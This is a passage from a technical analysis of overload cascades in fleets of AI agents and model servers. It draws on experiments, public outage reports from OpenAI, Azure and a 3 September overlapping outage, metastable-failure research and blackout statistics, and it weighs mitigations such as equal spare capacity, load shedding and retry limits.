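Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, built a system in which agents review one another's work. An agent that keeps getting poor reviews stops receiving ordinary tasks, which go to others with the same skill. When two agents in a team of six switched to a much weaker model partway through, the team's accuracy stayed at about 83%. In networks of up to 576 agents where a third were degraded, the system isolated every degraded agent and accuracy stayed above 80%. However, the agents worked through the tasks one after another, so losing a third of the team never overloaded the others.

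Tests of the servers that run language models have included heavy loads. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes two servers that shared a stream of requests too large for one to handle. After the experimenters stopped one server, the other took all the requests for 148 seconds. The median wait for the first piece of output rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20, and six requests failed. With a standby that took over in 5.8 seconds, only one request failed. The overloaded server kept running, and the test had no third server that a cascade could have reached.

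*LUMEN* (2026) reports simulations of larger clusters. When a quarter of the servers failed, the average wait for the first piece of output rose from about 1 second to between 4.1 and 4.7 seconds, whether that quarter was one server or sixteen. This fits equal sharing, in which the load on each surviving server depends on the fraction of servers lost, not the number lost. But the surviving servers slowed down rather than failing.

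The example most like a cascade occurred in a test of backup providers. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 requests that moved at once from a failed provider to a fallback with a strict limit, such as 15 requests a minute. The software retried each rejected request after exactly two seconds, which turns 100 requests into up to 3,000 a minute, or 200 times the limit. The fallback stayed unavailable, and the software that connected the agents to the providers crashed. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes the same kind of failure and specifies that the first provider's outage was simulated. The overload in this case came from retries and a fixed limit, not from the agents' own capacities.

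The experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, in which agents compete for servers, does not provide the missing test either. One simulated server had a scripted outage, but both servers rejected excess requests, so overload could not make them fail.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

The missing experiment could begin by testing single agents under load. With 200 runs at each of ten load levels, the standard error of each failure rate would be at most 3.5 percentage points. Each level needs repeated runs because one agent's capacity can vary. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that manage many tasks, a system running a GLM model took on all 20 tasks in nine trials but only 5 to 10 in the other six.

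The experimenters would then build fleets of 10, 40 and 160 agents, each with a dispatcher that shares work equally. An agent would fail if it missed its deadlines for a set time or made too many errors, and it would stay down for the rest of the run. Each agent would have its own server or its own fixed allowance from a provider, to keep the agents' capacities as independent as possible. In each run, the experimenters would remove 10% of the agents at random and let the dispatcher reassign their work.

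Suppose the load tests gave the same results as for the claims agents, with capacities spread evenly from 12 to 20 files an hour, and each agent started with 11. The exact formula from Burkholz and colleagues gives these predictions:

| Agents in the fleet | Agents removed | Mean-field estimate | Exact chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | all fail | 18% |
| 40 | 4 | all fail | 51% |
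| 160 | 16 | all fail | 93% |

The load on each survivor is 12.2 files an hour in all three fleets, so any difference between them comes from their size. With 100 runs per fleet, the standard error of the observed chance would be at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the exact predictions from one another and from the mean-field estimate.

The starting load of 11 is about 2% above the mean-field transition for a 10% loss. The experimenters should also test loads 25% below, 10% below and 10% above the transition. At the lowest load, they would need 300 runs without a collapse to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a collapse is below 1%. With 100 runs at each of the other three loads, testing the three fleets would take 126,000 agent-runs in total. Stand-ins like Itkin's could cover further loads cheaply, once the experimenters have checked them against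 the real fleets.

Three comparisons would help explain the results:

- **Dropped work:** remove the same agents but discard their tasks. Any failures that still occur are not due to reassigned work.
- **Named backups:** send each failed agent's work to two particular agents instead of the whole fleet.
- **A shared provider:** give all the agents one common allowance, so that they can slow down together.

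For every run, the experimenters should record the final failure fraction, the order and time of the failures, and each agent's queue and error rate. They should also track where each task went and how many copies of it existed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a related test of how fleets recover from lost capacity, and its measurements include queue length, retries, the slowest response times and duplicated actions in outside systems.

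Experiments should keep recording after the load falls, or the failure fraction could miss agents that fail later. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a language-model server overloaded by a short surge had not recovered after 12 minutes at 60% of its estimated capacity, because retries kept refilling its queue.

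## What outages show about shifting load

Outages of AI services provide some of the evidence that the experiments lack, because the work moves between real machines that can fail, though these are servers, databases and providers rather than teams of agents.

An outage is an overload cascade only if work shifted from a failed unit overloads others. A shared cause can look similar from outside, because it also stops several units within a short time. Investigators can usually tell the two apart by checking load records.

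| | Shifted load | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Order of failures | receivers fail after the first unit | units fail together or in any order |
| Load on the units that fail later | rises before they fail | may not change |
| Units that receive no extra work | keep working | may fail too |
| What ends the outage | more capacity or less traffic | repairing or reversing the fault |

The last row is the weakest test because extra machines would help whether the cause was shifting load or a shared fault. A shared fault that removes half the machines also leaves the rest short of capacity.

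### OpenAI's incident reports

On 14 July 2026, a routing change at OpenAI sent far more web traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI (2026) reported that this part was overloaded for about 40 minutes, so some users could not load ChatGPT or sign in. Service recovered about a minute after engineers reversed the change. No machine had failed beforehand, and OpenAI did not report that the overloaded machines passed their work on. The outage shows that a routing mistake can overload some machines while others have spare capacity, but it does not show that failures spread between machines.

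An outage on 4 February fits the cascade pattern much better. ChatGPT uses several copies of a database to check who is logged in, and a cloud provider took one copy offline for routine maintenance. OpenAI reported that its traffic moved to the remaining copies, which slowed under the sudden load, and login checks began to fail. Some services then retried their requests, which added traffic. The errors lasted 53 minutes and peaked at about 18% worldwide.

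OpenAI did not report how many copies there were, so an outsider cannot compare the outage with the equal-sharing equation. With five equally loaded copies, losing one would add 25% to the load on each of the others. With twenty, it would add only about 5%, and the retries would probably have mattered more.

A similar failure happened on 19 July. Maintenance made one copy of another login-related database unavailable, and OpenAI found that the remaining copies in the region could not handle the full workload. The failures also made caching less effective. A cache stores recent answers so that a service does not have to request them again, so the load on other services increased. The total work therefore grew as units failed, as it does when a system duplicates tasks.

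The automatic system for moving traffic out of the region moved too little, and protective controls began to reject requests. Engineers started redirecting traffic to other regions by hand at 7:46 a.m., and service recovered fully by 8:05. The outage ended when load that had been shifted onto one region's overloaded databases was moved to more distant regions with spare capacity.

Other outages come from a shared fault but look like cascades at first. On 2 June, a configuration change made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a shared system, using up capacity that several products needed. OpenAI reported that its coding tool Codex rejected requests with a "too many requests" error code. The system that counts requests had stopped working properly, and users had not in fact sent too many. An outside observer who relied on error codes would have mistaken the fault for a surge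 in demand.

The outage of 23 July is harder to classify because it came in two waves. An infrastructure provider accidentally removed network routes during maintenance, and OpenAI's engineers moved traffic away from the affected region. After service started to recover, the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods dropped traffic in more regions. The redirected traffic might have triggered those defences. But OpenAI did not report that it did, or that any receiving machines were overloaded, so the known facts suggest a shared cause.

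OpenAI reported that on 30 July some conversations needed more processing than the available machines could provide, and service recovered after engineers added capacity. It mentioned retries only among the things it planned to test. In the mean-field calculation, this shortage is overload at the starting load, before any work moves. During a similar shortage on 10 February, OpenAI deliberately rejected some requests and switched off certain retries to help the system recover.

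Three more outages had shared causes:

- **4 March:** a scheduling system carried out a backlog of changes all at once, which OpenAI found had taken many model servers out of service together.
- **21 July:** an infrastructure provider restarted a login database twice, and OpenAI reported errors for people trying to sign in.
- **25 July:** a faulty configuration disrupted several products, and OpenAI had to remove it a second time after an automatic system reinstalled it.

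Only two of these ten outages, on 4 February and 19 July, clearly involved a lost unit whose work overloaded others. In both cases the overloaded units were databases, not the servers that run the models. The ten reports come from one company and are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how common such cascades are.

### When a shared fault and shifted load combine

The two causes can also act together. On 24 April 2026, part of a networking service failed in one of the three zones of Microsoft's East US cloud region, and customers had trouble creating or changing resources. A second zone had problems about two hours later. The first zone recovered at 19:02 UTC. At 19:05, the third began to fail "as load redistributed across the region", according to Azure (2026), Microsoft's public record of cloud incidents.

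Microsoft also found that a recent update to the networking service had a fault that made failed parts slower to rebuild and more likely to fail again. Other regions had received the same update without showing the problem. Plausibly, the update weakened all three zones and the shifting load then exposed the weakness. If so, the zones' capacities were not independent, and the binomial bound would have been unsafe.

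### Three AI services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. The companies' status updates, some of them available through press reports and the monitoring service Pulsetic, give this timeline:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | errors rise on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | the Grok outage begins |
| 7:43 | a routing error begins at OpenAI |
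| 8:17 | OpenAI puts a fix for the routing error in place |
| 9:16 | the Claude outage ends |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:07 | the last affected service recovers |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) preserves the updates on Claude's recovery, and its *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) preserves those on OpenAI's incident. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 7:43 to 9:16. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI recorded a second period of errors after the routing fix. Without that second period, the overlap would have been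 only 34 minutes.

ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* describes speculation on social media that people who could not use Grok or Claude switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour after those of the other two. If it happened, it was a cascade between providers in which each customer's choice of fallback determined where the load went.

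However, none of the companies' statements gives the number of users who moved or shows that ChatGPT was over capacity. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, and the outage of 14 July shows that bad routing alone can be enough to cause one. Extra users may still have contributed, because heavy traffic can expose a routing fault. Users moving from Grok also cannot easily explain the Claude outage, which began slightly before Grok's.

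**Shared computing facilities.** This explanation fits Grok and Claude better. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a SpaceXAI customer and pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity across the Colossus and Colossus II facilities, according to a SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

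The two services may not run in the same building, though. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the first Colossus to its other data centres before renting it out. Anthropic attributed its outage to an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier. A fault in Memphis is therefore a likely but unconfirmed cause of the Claude outage. If it was the cause, the two services failed because of a shared fault, not because load shifted between them. These accounts don't connect OpenAI to the Memphis site. ITPro found no reported downtime that day at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

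AI services have so many incidents that some will overlap by chance. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) lists ten incidents in September 2026 for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other software use its models, or about one every 72 hours. The combined Grok and Claude outages lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. If ChatGPT has incidents at the same rate as the API and at random times, there is about a 5% chance that one will start during any given period of that length. Over dozens of outages, such an overlap would be unsurprising.

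Chance poorly explains why Grok and Claude failed seven minutes apart. At the same rate of incidents, the chance that one service has an incident starting within seven minutes of a given incident at the other is about 0.3%. The simplest explanation is therefore that Grok and Claude shared a fault and OpenAI had a separate routing error. User migration is possible but unproven. As of 4 September, public information had not confirmed a common cause for the three outages, according to Xinhua.

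### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original fault is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger, such as a network fault, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there.

For example, suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. Each request that times out is retried once. If a short fault makes every request time out, the load doubles to 1,200. At that load the server is too slow to answer in time, so requests keep timing out even after the fault ends. It can recover only if the normal load falls below 500 a second or the retries stop.

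A load between 500 and 1,000 is therefore safe only until a fault occurs. The server might run at 600 for months without any sign of trouble, so a good record at that load is little evidence of how it would behave after a fault. The language-model server in the previous section, which stayed overloaded at 60% of its estimated capacity, had the same kind of problem.

The equal-sharing equation has a similar feature. With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a starting load of 0.24, it has two solutions, at which 40% and 60% of the agents have failed. Suppose agents can restart whenever their load is within their capacity. If a temporary fault stops half of them, the failed share settles back to 40%. If it stops more than 60%, the rest fail too, and they all stay down after the fault ends because any agent that restarts alone receives all the work. The mean-field estimate of 40%, correct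 before the fault, would then be far too low.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for metastable failures and found 22 at 11 organisations (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Retries were the most common feedback loop, present in more than half of the cases. Because the search was for this kind of failure, the 22 cases show that it occurs widely but not what share of all outages it causes.

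An AI outage on 29 May 2026 had some of the same features. A component that balances requests for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service ran short of memory. Engineers disabled the faulty part at 12:17 UTC, and service began to recover. By 14:40 the problem had returned, because an internal service was sending a flood of retries without an adequate limit. The outage ended only after engineers moved those retries to separate machines. Azure's account is preliminary and does not establish that the first fault set off the retries, so this may have been a metastable failure or two related overloads.

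Service recovered from the OpenAI outage of 14 July within about a minute once traffic returned to its normal route, so the outage was not metastable. An outsider can test for metastability without any load data by checking how quickly a system recovers after engineers remove the trigger.

### What blackout records can and cannot settle

Power grids have much longer records than AI services. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found that their sizes had a heavy tail. Very large blackouts are rare, but much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve.

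Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, tested this pattern on 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002. Among blackouts that affected more than about 230,000 customers, the best fit implied that those at least ten times as large are about 20 times rarer. Only around 59 blackouts were above that size, too few to rule out other distributions, such as the lognormal, in which the probability of a blackout eventually falls faster as size increases.

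Researchers also disagree about what produces it:

- **Grids drift towards the transition.** Carreras and colleagues suggest that growing demand uses up spare capacity until blackouts prompt engineers to add more. These two pressures keep the grid close to the point where cascades of every size are possible.
- **Design trades common failures for rare ones.** Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, show that a system built to withstand the most likely faults can have a heavy tail without being near a transition, because it remains fragile to faults that its designers did not plan for.
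- **Cities differ greatly in size.** Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids*, trace the heavy tail to the heavy-tailed sizes of cities. A modest number of line failures can cause a huge blackout if they cut off a very large city.

The first explanation suggests that if AI providers add capacity only when shortages force them to, a safety margin measured today will shrink, so the estimate would need frequent updates. The third suggests that if a few customers account for most of the work, harm could have a heavy tail even when the number of failed agents does not. An assessor who measured only the fraction of agents that failed would miss that risk.

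All three explanations predict a heavy tail, so blackout sizes can't show which one is right. To identify the mechanism, researchers need to know the load on each line and the order in which lines fail. The equivalent data are missing for most AI outages.

### How much a few incidents reveal

Neither of OpenAI's two clear examples of shifted load ended in total collapse. If every such incident has the same independent chance of total collapse, that chance could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Ten incidents without a collapse would lower this upper limit only to 26%.

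Fitting a curve to small incidents and extending it to large ones can give very uncertain estimates. For blackouts, the best fit from Clauset and colleagues implies that events at least 100 times as large are about 400 times rarer, but a change of one standard error in either direction makes that figure 100 or 1,600. The method fails if the distribution of outcomes has two peaks, as it often does under equal sharing, because small incidents then follow a different pattern from collapses.

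OpenAI's reports also omit the number of times a database copy went offline without causing an overload. The two overloads would suggest a chance of about 1% per loss if copies went offline 200 times in all, but about 50% if they went offline only four times.

Public databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, an AI-generated entry about the 3 September outages, has no data on load or causes. It also lists Google's Gemini among the outages that the companies confirmed, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's records. The analyst Charlie Dai, quoted in ITPro, argues that businesses cannot accurately assess systemic risk when providers leave the cause of overlapping failures unclear.

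To make outages useful for testing an overload estimate, operators would have to publish:

- the number of units, with the load and capacity of each before the first failure;
- the load on each unit during the outage, minute by minute, and where the extra work came from;
- the number of retries, separate from first requests;
- the time each unit failed, which may be earlier than the first notice on a status page;
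- the data centres, networks and login systems that the units share;
- every loss of a unit, including those that caused no further failures, and the period the record covers.

The number of first requests to ChatGPT each minute between 6 and 8 a.m. on 3 September would do much to test the migration theory. If requests climbed well above the usual Thursday level after Grok and Claude failed, users probably did move. OpenAI would then also have to show how much traffic its routing system could handle. If requests stayed at their usual level until 7:43, displaced users aren't needed to explain the routing error.

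## What to change when the bound is too weak

An operator may measure everything carefully and still get a weak bound. For example, 100 agents with a starting load of L = 0.24 and independent capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1 have about a one-in-six chance of total collapse. The table shows how several changes would affect this group.

| Change | Mean-field estimate | Clearance | Approximate chance that all fail | Main cost |
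|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.020 | 1 in 6 | none |
| Add 20% to every capacity | 28% | 0.106 | 1 in 200 | a fifth more computing |
| Refuse one task in six | 28% | 0.106 | 1 in 200 | lost or delayed work |
| Give every agent the average capacity, 0.5 | 0% | 0.52 | almost 0 | moving capacity between agents |
| Assign all work according to capacity | 0% | not applicable | almost 0 | up-to-date figures for every agent |
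| Merge ten such groups into one | 40% | 0.020 | 1 in 20 | a cascade can reach all 1,000 agents |

Adding capacity and refusing work have the same effect because only the ratio of load to capacity matters. The fourth and fifth changes have a larger effect and require neither.

### Where to put spare capacity

Zhang and Yağan prove that the best arrangement gives every unit the same amount of spare capacity, however much work each one does. The proof assumes equal sharing, random initial failures, a very large group, and a fixed average load and average spare capacity. The group can then lose any fraction of its units up to

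average spare capacity / average capacity

without a single further failure. Under equal sharing every survivor receives the same extra load, so if all have the same room, none fails until all do. No other arrangement can survive a larger loss, because beyond that point the survivors don't have enough room in total.

Engineers often make each component's spare capacity proportional to its load. In simulations with an average load of 30 and an average spare capacity of 10, giving every component the same spare capacity protected the system against random losses of up to 25%. With proportional spare capacity, a loss of about 10% could bring the whole system down.

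The forty claims agents have an average capacity of 16 files an hour and a load of 11 each, so their average spare capacity is 5. They can safely lose only three agents because the weakest has room for one more file an hour. If all forty had a capacity of 16, they could safely lose twelve.

An operator usually can't move capacity from one copy of a model to another, but can get the same effect by moving work. An agent with a capacity of 12 files an hour could start with 7, and one with a capacity of 20 could start with 15, so that each has room for 5 more. With the same total work, the group can now lose about twelve random agents.

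The busiest agents now have more work to pass on, so the assumption of random failures matters. If the busiest agents fail first, the group can survive losing only ten. Equal spare capacity may still be the best choice in that case. In *Optimizing Robustness against Cascading Failures under Max-Load Targeted Attack*, Ozel, Sinopoli and Yagan (2018) studied systems that lose their most heavily loaded lines first, and equal spare capacity also performed best in their numerical tests.

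The main drawback is that collapse comes without warning. Errors in measuring capacity also reduce the benefit. If the agents' true spare capacities range from 4 to 6 files instead of all being 5, the safe number of random losses drops from about 12 to about 10.

Some agents have two kinds of load that cannot substitute for each other, such as processing and memory. For these, İrsoy and Yağan found that the operator should divide the total spare capacity between the two kinds in proportion to their average loads, then share each part equally among the agents, so that neither kind runs out of room before the other.

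None of these results covers local sharing, where the best place for spare capacity depends on the network. *TANGCO* describes a neural network that learns where to put spare capacity. The program proposes an allocation, simulates cascades from many random sets of initial failures, and adjusts the allocation to increase the average share of units that survive. *TANGCO* compares this method with the best of four simple rules, which allocate spare capacity equally or in proportion to load, the number of neighbours, or the work that neighbours might pass on.

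The learned allocations beat the best simple rule in all 450 tests on artificial networks and in 40 of 45 on real ones, with gains of 1.6% to 246%. The gains were largest on networks with a few very well-connected units. In the other five tests, on a road network and a power grid with little spare capacity, no allocation could enable the network to survive the loss of even about 1% of its units.

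These percentages can make the improvement sound larger than it is. The score is the average share of units still working after random losses of 0 to 50%, so a system with no cascades would score 0.75. On a network of airline routes, the score rose from 0.076 to 0.262, a big improvement but still far below 0.75. On the American power grid, a gain of 59% meant a rise from 0.022 to 0.034.

The method maximises average survival, which is the more serious limitation for an operator worried about rare collapses. An allocation could raise the average without reducing the risk of a collapse. With a few dozen agents, the operator could run similar simulations but choose the allocation with the lowest probability of losing more than half of the agents.

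### Sending work where there is room

A dispatcher can also send each task to an agent with room for it, without changing any agent's capacity. If it can reach all forty claims agents and knows their capacities, the group fails only when the survivors' total capacity falls below 440 files an hour. That happens after about twelve random losses, or ten if the strongest agents fail first. These limits are the same as when all agents have equal spare capacity.

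Pratap and Hans proved that when each agent has only a few backups, every subset of the failed agents, not just the full set, needs enough room among its own backups. Suppose agents A and B fail with 8 tasks each. A's only backup is C, so C needs room for 8 tasks. B can use C or D. If C has room for 6 tasks and D has room for 10, together they have room for all 16, but at least two of A's tasks will go unserved.

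Equal sharing makes this worse because it would also send half of B's tasks to C, which would then need room for 12. Pratap and Hans propose planning all the transfers together, which here means sending B's tasks to D. Their method first minimises the work left unserved, then the highest percentage of capacity in use on any surviving agent.

The planned transfers were tested on networks of 100 units, each at 10% of capacity. In every run, two units with a shared neighbour failed at the same time under a large extra load. Each method had 1,610 runs on a square grid and 3,000 on networks with a few highly connected units. The planned transfers caused no further failures in any run. Equal sharing caused some, and so did a rule that divided each failed unit's load according to its neighbours' spare capacity. That rule handled each failed unit separately, so it could overload a neighbour that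 two of them shared.

At the largest extra load, planning left less work unserved on the grid than either alternative did, but it left more on the other networks. The method plans only one step ahead, so the best transfers now can leave worse options later. The units were also nearly idle before the test, and no new work arrived. A busy team of agents would have much less spare capacity for transfers, and its dispatcher would need current figures for every agent's load and capacity.

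### Refusing work

If total work exceeds total capacity, no routing rule can help, and the dispatcher needs to refuse some work. Refusing work also helps when the dispatcher has to share work equally. For example, under equal sharing, with a starting load of 0.26 and capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a very large group loses every agent. The next table shows the effect of refusing a share of all incoming work before any agent takes it on.

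| Share refused | Remaining load | Mean-field estimate | Clearance | Approximate chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 100% | none | 44% |
| 4% | 0.2496 | 48% | 0.0008 | 28% |
| 10% | 0.234 | 37% | 0.033 | 12% |
| 23% | 0.20 | 28% | 0.106 | 0.5% |

Refusing 4% of the work is just enough to avoid collapse in the mean-field calculation, but a real group of 100 agents would still collapse more than a quarter of the time. Restoring the clearance found at 0.20 requires refusing almost six times as much work.

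Dropping work only after agents fail is less reliable. Ozel and colleagues studied lines with loads spread evenly from 10 to 30 and spare capacities from 10 to 60. Their formulas predict that if a random 60% of these lines fail, the rest will all fail too if overloaded lines pass on their full load, but 24% of the original lines will survive if overloaded lines drop it. Giving every line the same spare capacity, 35, would save all the remaining 40% without dropping any load. They prove that equal spare capacity gives the best average survival over all sizes of initial loss, whatever share of their load overloaded lines drop. For initial losses above 64%, though, dropping the load saves some lines, while equal spare capacity alone saves none.

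Agents that work in long sessions may need a different kind of refusal. A model server keeps each session's processed text in memory, so at the next step it has to process only the new text. If too many sessions are open, the server runs out of memory and has to reprocess whole conversations. Sessions then take longer, more of them overlap, and the memory shortage gets worse.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, made a server collapse in this way by doubling the rate of new sessions for four minutes. Six minutes after the burst, they tried several remedies. Refusing new sessions while too many were open rescued 2 of 8 collapsed runs and took over 20 minutes. Refusing new sessions and also pausing some open sessions between steps, so that the rest fitted in memory, rescued all 7 collapsed runs within six minutes. Sessions that arrived in the next 20 minutes took a median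 of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed.

With a larger model and recorded coding sessions, pausing restored the server's efficiency, but the queue kept growing because sessions still arrived slightly faster than the server could finish them.

Acting early loses less work than waiting until the system is overloaded. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* that doubling arrivals for ten minutes cut useful output by about 88% over the following hour. More memory raised the load from which the simulated system could recover, but didn't always remove the danger. In simulations of surges three to six times the normal rate, limiting the number of open sessions prevented the collapse. The controller that set this limit refused at most 2.2% of sessions and completed at least 95%.

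### Limits on retries and transfers

Callers often retry refused requests, which can undo the benefit of refusing them. In the tests in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, each call could be attempted up to four times, so new calls arriving at 60% of a server's capacity could raise the load to 2.4 times its capacity. Cancelling abandoned attempts did not restore service, because the server spent most of its time on prompts it would later abandon.

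Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service, but only about half of the calls made during the surge got an answer, roughly the same share as with no limit. A second remedy connected each retry to the first attempt if that attempt was still running, so the retry added no work. With this remedy, every call got an answer, though between a third and a half of the surge calls got it late. It worked only if the server did not cancel the first attempt before the retry arrived, and a ten-second delay before cancelling was enough.

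A retry limit also makes the overload calculation more trustworthy because it caps the extra work in advance. With a 10% limit, a starting load of 0.20 can rise to at most 0.22, which reduces the clearance from 0.106 to 0.062. The group stays below the transition only if its starting load is below 0.227. In an example from *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), a server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A 10% limit would cap its load at 33, leaving some capacity to clear a backlog.

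*FailureAtlas* recommends longer, randomly varied waits between retries and a shared switch that stops all calls to a failing provider. Random waits spread out simultaneous retries but don't reduce their total number, so they complement a limit on retries rather than replace it.

Operators can also limit how much capacity an automatic system may remove at once. During the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, health checks failed on healthy machines, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Automatic failover then took working capacity out of service, and some customers' remaining machines could not carry the load. The connection errors stopped after engineers disabled automatic failover. AWS responded with a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

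The dispatcher for the forty claims agents could follow a similar rule, removing at most three agents before asking a person to check. This protects against false alarms, but if more than three agents really have failed, their work has to wait for the check. A strict limit can also delay recovery, as in the OpenAI outage of 19 July, when an automatic system moved too little traffic away from an overloaded region.

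Moving work more slowly gives the operator time to add capacity or refuse tasks, but it doesn't change the final failure fraction in the equal-sharing equation, because all of the work arrives eventually.

### One pool or several

Suppose an operator has 1,000 agents at a load of 0.20 and can let them all share work, or divide them into ten separate pools of 100. If capacities are independent, the binomial bound puts the chance that the single pool collapses below one in a billion. Each small pool has about a 0.5% chance, so the chance that at least one of the ten collapses is

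1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 5%

The average hardly changes, since these collapses add only about 0.4 percentage points to the expected loss. The ten pools would almost never all collapse together by chance.

The comparison changes if something unusual happens. The table gives the approximate share of all 1,000 agents lost, assuming that each team's work stays in its own pool in the divided system.

| Event | One pool of 1,000 | Ten pools of 100 |
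|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 28% | 28%, or 35% if one pool collapses |
| One team's work doubles | 33% | 35% |
| One team's work rises fivefold | 100% | 35% |
| A provider fault halves every capacity | 100% | 100% |

When one team's work doubles, a single shared pool spreads the extra tasks across all its agents, and its load rises only to 0.22. With separate pools, that team's pool has to take all the extra tasks, and it collapses. If the team's work rises fivefold, the single pool's load reaches 0.28, which is above the transition, and every team loses its service. Separate pools limit that loss to 100 agents plus the usual failures elsewhere. They don't protect against the provider fault, which reaches every pool directly.

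One large pool is better when surges are small compared with the total spare capacity and the agents fail independently. Separate pools are better when one team's surge or faulty update could overwhelm everyone, and when losing one pool is much less harmful than losing them all.

A compromise is to let pools take on each other's work up to a fixed limit, but small pools can safely accept little extra. Suppose one pool collapses and each of the other nine accepts 10% more work. Together they take on 90% of the collapsed pool's normal work, and the load on each rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Each pool's chance of collapse then rises from about 0.5% to 4%, so the chance that at least one more collapses is over one in four.
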